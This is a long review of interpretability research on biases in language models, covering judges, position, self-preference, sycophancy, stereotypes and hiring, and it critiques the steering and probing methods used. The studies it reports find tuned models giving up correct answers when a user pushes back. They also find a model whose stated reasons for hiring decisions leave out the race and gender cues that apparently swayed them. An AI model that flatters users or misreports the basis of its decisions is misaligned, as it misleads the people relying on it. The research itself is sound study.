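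The probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings that the judges never saw. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the judge's output in the same way, and this probe still did worse than the one trained on hidden states. They describe their evidence as correlational. It shows that information about quality is available late in the model, but the judge may not use it to produce a score.

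### Does the region mark the cue or the bias?

Adding a note about reviewers should change a judge's hidden state even if the note doesn't affect the score, because the judge still has to process the words. Several of the results suggest that the displaced region partly reflects this processing.

Xu and colleagues coloured their map by score and found no relation between an answer's score and its cluster. They take this to mean that the clusters represent bias rather than differences in scoring, but a bias in scoring should have some connection with the scores. Answers with a scholarly tone were among those displaced on the map, although that cue raised Llama's average score by only 0.17. The researchers also say that many altered inputs did not change the score at all.

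A classifier using features of the hidden states could tell cued answers from uncued ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Predicting whether a score would fall by at least one point was harder. For this task, Xu and colleagues trained a linear model on projections onto the bias directions at every layer. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, and between 0.80 and 0.83 with other choices of benchmarks. They attribute the gap between 0.97 and 0.82 to the size of the displacement, because every cue shifts the hidden states but only some shifts are large enough to lower the score.

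The linear model might also succeed by detecting which cue is present. Majority disapproval lowered scores by 1.56 points on average and an emotional tone by only 0.07, so a predictor that used only the type of cue would do better than chance. The paper's baselines do not include such a predictor. A better test would be to rank answers with the same cue by displacement and check whether the most displaced lost the most points.

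The comparison with a text-based detector does not settle this either, because the detector, GPT-4o mini, had no training on Llama's scores, whereas the linear model did. GPT-4o mini read the altered answers and estimated how likely each was to receive a lowered score, with an AUROC of 0.62 on the unseen benchmarks and 0.63 on the whole test set. A fairer baseline is a linear model trained on general principal components of the hidden states, without the bias directions. It reached 0.84 on the whole test set, compared with 0.85 for the projections onto the bias directions. Hidden states do help predict lowered scores, but the bias directions add very little to their general components.

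The choice of examples makes the interpretation even harder. All six estimators used only cases whose scores had moved by at least two points, and the classifiers used only the most distant of these. Selecting on the outcome makes the region look more closely tied to lowered scores than it would across all cued answers. Selecting distant states also makes the two groups easier to separate.

Xu and colleagues defend the first choice by comparing it to a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who already have a disease. They argue that if a cue does not move the score, there is no scoring failure to explain. They add that the correction kept at least 80% of its effect on held-out answers, and that the linear model worked on benchmarks they had not used to estimate the directions.

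Testing on held-out answers does not resolve the objection, because those answers had also lost at least two points. The prediction result is a better reply, since it covers answers whose scores did not fall, but it has the weaknesses described above. The medical comparison also suggests a missing control group. A case-control study compares sick people with healthy ones, some of whom will have had the same exposure. The equivalent here would be to compare cued answers that lost points with answers that carried the same cue but did not lose points. The classifiers instead compared cued answers that lost points with uncued answers, which differ in both wording and score.

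Xu and colleagues claim only "interventional sufficiency", meaning that pushing hidden states along the direction is enough to change scores. They do not claim that cues normally affect scores this way, and they say that tracing the cue's effect through the model, for example by patching along particular paths, would be a separate test. They also do not report how their correction changes the scores of uncued answers that deserve low scores. If it raised those scores by a similar amount, it would be making the judge more lenient in general.

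### Position bias: a direction built from rules

Researchers can also build a bias direction without using the model's own biased answers. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that favour an answer because of its position in a list. Its method, SteerFair, relies on this bias following a rule that people can write down in advance.

1. List the possible rules, such as "always choose the first option" and "always choose the last option".
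2. Take questions without known answers, put the options in different orders, and attach to each the answer that the rule requires, right or wrong.
3. Run these texts through the model and record the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) at the last token. For each rule, take the first principal component of these outputs.
4. Remove the overlap between the rules' directions, average them, and subtract the result while the model answers new questions.

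Adila and colleagues tested three models that answer questions about images. LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether a caption was correct varied with the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. Steering reduced the standard deviation to 5.4 points, while average accuracy went from 71.0% to 71.5%. For InstructBLIP, steering reduced the standard deviation from 24.2 points to 0.6, but average accuracy was 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

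The directions did not transfer reliably between datasets. A direction from another dataset reduced LLaVA's spread on the caption questions to 1.5 points, more than the direction from the caption questions did. But when the researchers applied the direction from the caption questions to InstructBLIP on the other dataset, InstructBLIP's score fell from 1,176 to 844 and its spread rose from 15 to 55.

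The principal components may also have captured something other than the rule. Every example for a given rule follows that rule, and principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the examples' average, which removes what they share. The largest remaining variation could be between texts that end in "yes" and texts that end in "no". Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem with word vectors by applying the analysis to differences within pairs. SteerFair's labels are independent of the model's biased answers, but this does not guarantee that its directions represent position.

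### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text that it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this self-preference and distinguishes it from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from that of others. A model could prefer its own text without recognising it, and neither term implies that a model has a concept of itself.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a self-preference direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose the better summary of each pair. Three other models voted on the same pairs, and the researchers used those votes to separate Llama's votes for its own summaries into justified and unjustified ones. They built some steering vectors at layer 14 from the difference in mean activations between unbiased and biased examples,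 and trained others to change Llama's vote.

The difference-in-means vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, but also 87 to 93% of the justified ones. They changed only 20 to 23% of Llama's votes when it had correctly chosen GPT-3.5's summary. The best trained vector reversed 97% of the unjustified votes and 47% of the justified ones. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation.

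The way the examples were sorted suggests a simpler explanation. The biased examples all ended in a vote for Llama's own summary, and the unbiased ones apparently ended in a vote for the other. The difference between their averages could therefore represent "choose the other summary", without indicating whether that choice is fair. Such a vector would reverse both justified and unjustified votes for Llama's own summary and leave most votes for the other summary unchanged, which is close to what happened.

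Much of the measured self-preference may not be about authorship in the first place. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, point out that a judge tends to produce a bad answer when a question is hard for it. It may then also find it hard to recognise the better answer, and vote for its own bad one by chance. They controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model:

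self-preference = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

In both cases the alternative is the same better answer. Across the experiments they repeated, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B had seemed to prefer its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time. With the control, the figure was −7.6 percentage points, meaning it chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. On a set of open-ended requests, its self-preference fell from 39.1% to 6.8 percentage points. Barzdukas and colleagues had no such control when they built their vectors, so many of the votes they classed as biased may have come from Llama's uncertainty about which summary was better.

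## Answers that follow a suggested choice

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added cues that pointed to a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, then compared the cases where a model followed the cue with those where it did not. Following the cue is called sycophancy when the cue is a user's mistaken opinion. The study of biased judges did not make the equivalent comparison, between answers that lost points and answers that carried the same cue but kept their scores.

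### Seven cues and two outcomes

The cues come from an earlier benchmark, and only the first is an opinion that the user states:

- **Suggested answer:** the user says which option they believe is right.
- **Post hoc:** a fabricated earlier reply makes it look as if the model has already chosen the wrong option.
- **Distractor fact:** a true but irrelevant statement points towards the wrong option.
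- **Distractor argument:** an irrelevant argument supports the wrong option.
- **Wrong examples:** the prompt includes sample questions with wrong answers.
- **Squares:** in the sample questions, an ending in the word "squares" goes with a particular letter.
- **Hindsight:** the sample answers follow a pattern of hindsight bias.

Gupta and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text (pretraining), and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests and hold conversations (post-training). The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

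Suppose a question asks for the largest planet, with the options A Mars, B Saturn, C Jupiter and D Neptune, and the model answers C. In the cued version, the user adds that they think the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the pair of prompts counts as flipped, and if it still answers C, the pair counts as resisted. The researchers discarded pairs in which the model got the uncued question wrong.

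For each cue and dataset, they took the hidden states at the last token of the cued prompts, joined all the layers into one long vector, and computed a difference in means:

d = (average h of flipped pairs − average h of resisted pairs) / (length of that difference)

Both groups contain the cue, so d cannot simply mark its presence. But the labels are the model's own answers, so d might just encode those answers. For example, if the cues had suggested B more often than other letters, d might partly mean "answer B". Balancing the letters within each group changed a model's mean AUROC by at most 0.041, so a preference for particular letters is an unlikely explanation, but the groups may differ in other ways.

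### Predicting flips and undoing them

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the directions transfer by building each from all but one dataset and using it to rank pairs from the dataset left out. The mean AUROC ranged from 0.69 for Mistral to 0.82 for Qwen, compared with about 0.5 for random directions. Suggested answers were among the easiest cues to predict (0.76 to 0.88), while wrong examples were harder, with an AUROC of 0.60 on Mistral.

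When Gupta and colleagues used one layer at a time, the signal peaked between 55% and 74% of the way through each tuned model. In Llama the peak was at layer 17 of 32. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the same version of Llama by patching the last token's hidden state from a run without an opinion into a run where the user had stated a wrong one. This began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, which shows that the opinion had already reached the last token by then. The model retrieved its answer only from layer 17 onwards. Gupta and colleagues' direction is therefore strongest in Llama at about the layer where the model starts to retrieve its answer, so it may partly represent the model's choice of answer.

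To undo the flips, Gupta and colleagues subtracted the direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each model, they chose the strength that recovered the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of resisted answers correct.

| Tuned model | Flipped answers recovered | Resisted answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% |
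| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% |

Steering along random directions at the same strength recovered less than 5% of the flipped answers, so the effect is specific to the tested direction. But steering along that direction still left 80 to 93% of the flipped answers wrong. Stronger steering did not help much. Llama's best recovery rate was 29.2%, at five times the strength in the table.

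The losses also matter because most models had more resisted pairs than flipped ones. Qwen had 3,677 flipped pairs and 11,906 resisted ones. If the average rates applied to all of them, steering would restore about 740 of the flipped answers and spoil about 620 of the resisted ones. The same estimate for Gemma is about 760 restored and 260 spoiled.

Recovery may be low partly because much of the relevant information lies outside any single direction. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compares a model's hidden states under two opposite instructions, one of which made sycophantic answers more likely. Replacing only the part of the state along a sycophancy direction removed about 30% of the difference between the instructions, a large effect for one direction out of thousands. Replacing everything except that part removed 49%, and replacing the whole state removed 81%.

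### How firmly the model held its answer

Another difference between flipped and resisted pairs is how confident the model was to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated this from the influence of the cue. They call the right answer's lead over the suggested one, measured in logits, the gap. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead:

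push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The answer can change to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a suggestion has a push of 2, an answer that led by 3 still leads by 1, but an answer that led by 1 falls behind.

Yao and colleagues divided the questions that each model could answer into five groups, from the least to the most firmly held answers, and added the sentence "I think the answer is X". Across the groups, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three, while the gap grew much more. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mostly on the gap.

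This makes Gupta and colleagues' direction harder to interpret. If the flipped pairs are mainly the ones where the model was unsure, the direction may separate uncertain answers from confident ones, whatever the cue. One could check this by looking for the same distinction in the tuned models' hidden states before adding the cue. If those states predicted the flips almost as well, the direction would mostly represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues report this control only for the base models, where they used it to study the origin of the bias.

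### Does post-training create the bias?

Gupta and colleagues ran the same prompts on the base and tuned version of each model. The table gives the number of flipped pairs out of all flipped and resisted pairs.

| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
| Mistral | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
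| OLMo | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Four of the five base models rarely flipped. A base model might still represent the bias without acting on it, but with so few flips the researchers could not build a direction from its own answers. Instead, they labeled prompts by whether the tuned version had flipped or resisted, ran them through the base model, and looked for a direction in its hidden states that separated the two groups.

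Some separation could come from the questions alone, for example if the tuned model flipped more often on hard ones. To control for this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the same questions without the cue and subtracted the resulting AUROC from the original. The difference was 0.01 to 0.09 in the four base models that rarely flipped, and for Mistral it was indistinguishable from zero; Qwen's was slightly negative. The base and tuned directions were also nearly orthogonal in those four families, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes the bias, strengthening its direction three- to fivefold.

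That ratio compares the base models' improvement over uncued prompts with the tuned models' improvement over random directions, which is easier to achieve. When both are measured against chance, the contrast is smaller for suggested answers, with an average AUROC of 0.70 in the four base models and 0.83 in the tuned ones. The contrast remains large for the five other cues with comparable data, where the averages were 0.54 and 0.73 respectively.

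The borrowed labels also limit what a low AUROC can show, because they record which questions the *tuned* model flipped on. A base model could respond strongly to a cue but flip on different questions, and its hidden states would then predict the borrowed labels badly. The test shows that base models' hidden states poorly predict another model's flips, but those states may still represent the cue.

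The low flip counts may also have a simpler cause, since the Llama, Mistral and OLMo base models probably struggled with prompts written for tuned models. A model that isn't really answering the question has little opportunity to be swayed. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama's base model produced only 159 flipped or resisted pairs for suggested answers, while the tuned model produced 971. Yet when Yao and colleagues gave base models plain text ending in "Answer:", Llama's base model answered 64% of their MMLU questions correctly, close to the tuned model's 67%. Mistral and OLMo show the same mismatch. Some pairs may also have dropped out because the cue led the model to a third option.

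Qwen fits this explanation. Its base model produced 833 such pairs and its tuned model 1,000, so it could apparently handle the prompts, and it flipped often. Gupta and colleagues suggest a different reason, that Qwen's pretraining data included text that earlier tuned models had generated or filtered, but they could not test this.

Using their own prompts, Yao and colleagues found that base models followed a suggestion in the question more often than tuned ones did. Post-training had made the models hold their answers more firmly but had not weakened the push from the suggestion. Base models also gave more weight to some sources than others, for example to a professor over a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and released models on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the base and released models gave more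 weight to the same source.

Conversations gave the opposite result. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. The released models changed more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Post-training does seem to make models give up correct answers when challenged, although it doesn't create the tendency to treat a claim in the prompt as evidence.

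Developers often do post-training in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In preference training, it learns from choices between responses. Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 85% of their final sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of opinions, the base models already sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time.

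Gupta and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 also point to the supervised stage. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, though the problem with the prompts may have lowered the base model's rate. Later training changed the directions little, since those found after supervised fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the final model.

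### Why different cues need different directions

Qwen's results partly support the idea that every cue makes a model more suggestible in the same way, along a single direction. The directions for suggested answers, distractor facts, wrong examples and squares had cosines of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another. But in Llama, the directions for these four cues had an average cosine of 0.07 and were no more alike than those for other cues. Even cues that led to similar behaviour could have different directions. A suggested answer and a fabricated earlier answer both give the model something to agree with, but the cosine between their directions ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma.

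Steering shows more overlap between cues than these cosines suggest. At the strength that recovered the most flips, a cue's own direction restored 29.2% of flipped answers in Llama, another cue's direction 21.9%, and a random direction 0.8%. In Qwen the figures were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Another cue's direction restored about three quarters as many answers as the cue's own, even in Llama, where the directions were nearly perpendicular. This may be because the cosines cover all layers at once, while the effect may depend on a few layers where the directions agree. As with the cues that shift judges' scores, each direction seems to combine a shared part with a part of its own.

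Chen and colleagues also used patching to find the attention heads that carry a stated opinion to the last token, and their results suggest where the separate parts may come from. They ranked the early heads in the tuned Llama by their effect on sycophantic answers. Eight of the top ten stayed the same when the question was open-ended, when the user named a wrong answer later in the conversation, and when the user described that answer without using any of its words. But only four of the ten remained when the user just asked whether the model was sure. Some of the heads in this case carried the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. A user who only expresses doubt gives the model a reason to drop its answer but no other answer to adopt, so a correction for one kind of prompt may not work for the other.

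Ablating a small set of the opinion heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected its accuracy on questions without an opinion. The ablation removed far more than Gupta and colleagues' direction did, perhaps because the ablation acts before the model has settled on an answer. However, Chen and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered reliably, with the wrong suggestion that swayed it most. Mistral and Gemma also spread the opinion over more heads than Llama does.

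*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports an even sharper separation between three proposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier that saw only the text told them apart 57.8% of the time, whereas a probe on the hidden states separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a probe can succeed by detecting any consistent difference between the groups.

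### Probes that may detect the wording

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B: errors of judgement such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as choosing the first option. The researchers first used probes to distinguish ordinary prompts from prompts with an added instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. The probes were more than 99% accurate, even in the earliest layers, and the researchers realised that the probes were only detecting the added instruction.

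In the second design, both prompts contained guidance of similar length. For stereotypes, the guidance in one prompt was that demographic information often provides useful cues about people, and in the other that it does not reliably predict individual behaviour. The probes still reached an average accuracy of 97.8%, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

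However, the new prompts still differ in wording, and the same guidance texts recur across many tasks, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the text. The labels also record which guidance the model received, not whether its answer was biased. A better test would keep the wording the same and check whether the probe can predict which answers are biased, much as Gupta and colleagues did with flipped and resisted pairs. The information also may not always last into the answer. For response habits in Llama, the probe identified the guidance perfectly at the end of the prompt, but its AUROC was only 0.52 while the model was writing its answer.

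Huang and colleagues then subtracted the directions from the hidden states, which reduced their bias score by 26 to 32%. As the steering grew stronger, the score fell similarly in Llama and Qwen (correlation 0.62), although the average cosine between the two models' directions was only 0.01. They infer that the models organise the biases similarly but represent them in different directions.

A cosine near zero between two models' directions is little evidence that the directions differ in meaning, because separately trained models don't share a set of axes. The first number in a Llama hidden state does not correspond to the first number in a Qwen one, so even equivalent directions would look unrelated. Xu and colleagues found partly similar directions across their judge models, but only after aligning the models' spaces.

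A simpler explanation for the similar response curves is that a large enough disturbance in any direction lowers the bias score, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In the paper's controls, random directions reduced the score about as much as learned ones of the same strength. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference, and random directions did slightly better in three. A direction learned from one family of bias also worked nearly as well on the others, with an average reduction of 0.13 compared with 0.14 for the matching family. Huang and colleagues still argue that the learned directions capture something meaningful because these directions did 1.6% better on average.

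Such disturbances can also damage the model. In a preliminary test on ten simple questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5. The best bias reductions in Llama required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Huang and colleagues report that steering had almost no effect on Llama's performance across 25 other benchmarks, but they ran those tests at a strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09.

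## Hiring and assumed competence

Researchers built most of the directions for biased judges and suggested answers from cases where the bias had already appeared. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) instead builds a direction from sentences about expertise that mention no demographic group or decision. It uses this direction to test whether a user's gender, race or income changes how competent the user appears in the model's hidden states, even when the model's answers stay the same.

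### Measuring assumed competence

The expert sentences include "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice ones "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Fuentes and Mueller averaged the hidden states over each sentence at one middle layer and took the difference in means between the two groups, e. A prompt's expertise score, E, is the projection of its last token's hidden state onto this direction:

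E = h · e / ‖e‖

GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations. Each prompt was one of these questions followed by a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The researchers ran the prompts through the models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

In their causal diagram, the question and the user's details affect E, which in turn affects the answer. They treat profession, education and age as relevant to expertise, though age only distinguishes children from adults. They treat race, gender and socioeconomic status as irrelevant because these should not change a rational assessor's estimate once profession and education are fixed. By this definition, a model is biased if an irrelevant attribute affects either E or the answer, so it can be biased internally even if its outputs are not.

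To measure the answers, the researchers used reading level, since people tend to simplify their language for listeners who seem to know less. Reading level, L, is the average of two standard formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 15.79 × (share of words unfamiliar to fourth-graders) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering the other way lowered it. But the steering added at least five times the average difference between the representations of expert and novice sentences, and a word about gender or race would probably shift the representation much less than that.

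The score also passed most of its checks. For nearly all occupations, E was higher when the user's profession matched the question than when it came from an unrelated field. Adults scored higher than children in all three models, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in every model except Gemma 2 2B.

### What the scores show about race, gender and income

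The irrelevant attributes had less consistent effects. Gemma 2 2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users and low scores to White men. Adding a relevant occupation usually narrowed the differences in Gemma 2 2B and Llama but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

Reading level varied much less. It hardly changed with race or gender, but the models wrote more complex answers for high-income users in most occupations. In Gemma 2 9B, this output bias seems to be the opposite of the bias in the internal score, which was high for low-income users. The expertise direction therefore cannot explain the clearest demographic bias in that model's answers.

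The paper is inconsistent about race and gender. In the text, Fuentes and Mueller write that E responds to both, but in the caption to the relevant figure they report no significant differences between gender or race groups. The caption may refer only to reading levels, although the figure also shows E. Their hiring experiment has the same conflict. In the main text they describe internal signals that differ across demographic groups, but in the appendix they report no significant group differences in hiring rates or expertise scores.

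The data support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. E tracks some relevant facts about a user and also shifts with some irrelevant ones, most clearly income. Hidden bias by race or gender remains unproven. The paper also represents each group by a single term, such as "woman" or "low income", so even a significant difference might reflect the wording. Testing several phrases for the same group would show how much E varies with wording alone.

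### Steering hiring decisions

For the hiring task, the models read 111 résumés for an IT job and answered "Yes" or "No". Each résumé appeared with names suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. Fuentes and Mueller steered the last token along the expertise direction, which they had built without any hiring data. The table gives the share of candidates each model accepted.

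| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly affects hiring decisions, but this does not show that the models normally use it to make them. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones (0.17 versus 0.16). The researchers report no comparison with random directions. In Llama, they did steer against directions for collaboration and adaptability, which lowered the acceptance rate only to 85.4% and 88.5%, but they did not scale the vectors to a common length, so this steering may have been weaker.

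A second direction, built from relevant and irrelevant résumés for the same job, reduced Llama's acceptance rate to 2.7%. This result is less informative because the researchers selected the direction partly for its effect on the output. They chose the layer and token position where it most increased the logit for "Yes" relative to "No".

The hiring rates showed no significant demographic gap, but the experiment could easily have missed one. With 111 decisions per group, the 95% confidence intervals for Gemma 2 2B extend about nine percentage points either side of each rate. Llama accepted 423 of 444 candidates, which left little room for groups to differ. The expertise scores are also hard to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, men scored about 0.13 higher than women. That gap is tiny compared with the scores themselves, which were all about 35, but it is more than half the 0.23 gap between accepted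 and rejected candidates.

### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

The hiring task comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, in which Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a model can treat candidates equally under one prompt and unequally under another. They changed only the names and pronouns on 111 IT résumés and compared how often each group got an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. To make the prompts realistic, they added a company's name and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

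The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White candidates, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives this gap after the researchers edited the models' hidden states.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's company details | With Meta's details, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
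| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points, when given Meta's details. The models tended to favour women too, usually by less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the bias, but the bias persisted after they deleted that language. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the racial bias, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks added the demand for top candidates.

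The reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cues changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its explanations. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, describing the candidate's government experience as transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because of that experience.

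Fuentes and Mueller found no significant gap, but they used a short hiring prompt without company details, similar to the simple condition here. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a realistic setting.

### Editing race and gender out of the decision

Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of synthetic prompts to find directions for race and gender. For each direction, they took the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states and divided each entry by its standard deviation. They then set the hidden state's projection on each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, at every token and layer. Setting the projection to zero instead had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early tests.

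Since the directions came from different texts, the smaller gaps are good evidence that the directions represent more than the wording of the hiring prompts. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but listed membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. In Gemma 3 12B, this cue gave the Black-college candidates an average advantage of 7.6 points. After the edit, the other candidates had an advantage of 2.1 points.

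Karvonen and Marks report that the bias always stayed below 2.5% after the edit, but they averaged over the four instructions, so biases in opposite directions cancel out. For gender in Gemma 3 12B with Meta's details, the edited model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another. The average size of the gender gap, ignoring direction, was 2.6 points before the edit and 2.3 after it. Some of this is noise, since 5.4 points is a difference of only 12 decisions out of 222 for each gender. The racial gaps in this model did shrink under every instruction, from between 7 and 13 points to less than 3.

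The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In Gemma 3 12B, the overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but 67.0% is higher than the model's original rate for either White candidates (48.3%) or Black candidates (58.6%), so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. Mistral's overall rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, slightly below its original rate for White candidates. Most models lost little general knowledge, although Gemma 3 12B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell by 3.7 points.

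Later studies support the direction of the bias but usually find smaller effects. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names by at most 3.01 points. An experiment with 111 résumés could easily miss gaps of this size.

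*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 29 models across 177 occupations. Instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Base models showed much smaller effects. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-training also shifted decisions slightly towards Black and female candidates in ten open models. Both studies measure hiring bias again, but neither repeats the edit to hidden states.

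### Internal differences without visible effects

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that an internal difference can be called a bias even when outputs look fair, because nobody can test every prompt and a difference that has no effect in one setting may matter in another. In their mortgage example, Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of applicants with typically White names and 27.13% of otherwise identical applicants with typically Black names. Only 22 decisions differed across the 1,500 pairs.

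The average difference between the model's hidden states for the two groups nevertheless grew through most of the layers. When Tripathy and Buckmann added this difference at a middle layer for 32 approved applications with White names, the model rejected nearly all of them. Subtracting it rarely turned rejections of Black applicants into approvals. In Qwen 2.5 14B, however, steering changed decisions for Black applicants most easily.

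This shows that the difference can affect decisions, but only when it is greatly amplified. The difference was about 1% of the size of a hidden state, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. As a control, they built vectors from pairs of same-race names, and these had much less effect. But the control vectors were also much shorter, and the researchers apparently did not rescale them, so their length may explain the weaker effect.

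In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied eight models trained to avoid prejudice, including GPT-4, which did well on standard bias tests. In one task, the model matches words about weddings and offices to the names Julia and Ben. The bias score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings plus the share of Ben's that concern offices, minus 1. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means Julia got only wedding words and Ben only office words. The models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also made stereotyped choices when they had to compare two people, and GPT-4 tended to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones.

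These "implicit" biases are still biases in outputs, found by asking less direct questions. Bai and colleagues compared the associations in GPT-4's outputs with those in word vectors from separate OpenAI models and found a correlation of only 0.36 for individual prompts. The output associations also predicted GPT-4's decisions better than the vectors did. These results are a reason to test more kinds of output, but they do not show that a difference in hidden states is itself a bias.

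The argument against calling a difference in assumed competence a bias is that a model needs to represent demographic information to understand text about people. Bai and colleagues note that a "race-blind" model might be unable to detect stereotypes. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) makes the related point that such representations are "not inherently problematic", and that bias arises from how a model uses them. A difference in assumed competence is more worrying than one that only records a user's gender, because gender should not affect how competent the model assumes a user to be. But later layers may not use the difference, or the expertise direction may also respond to something harmless in the wording.

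It is therefore better to treat an internal difference as a warning until someone connects it to an output. Karvonen and Marks made a first attempt at this and found that models with more race- and gender-related features affecting their decisions in simple prompts tended to show more bias in realistic ones. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and the method did not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

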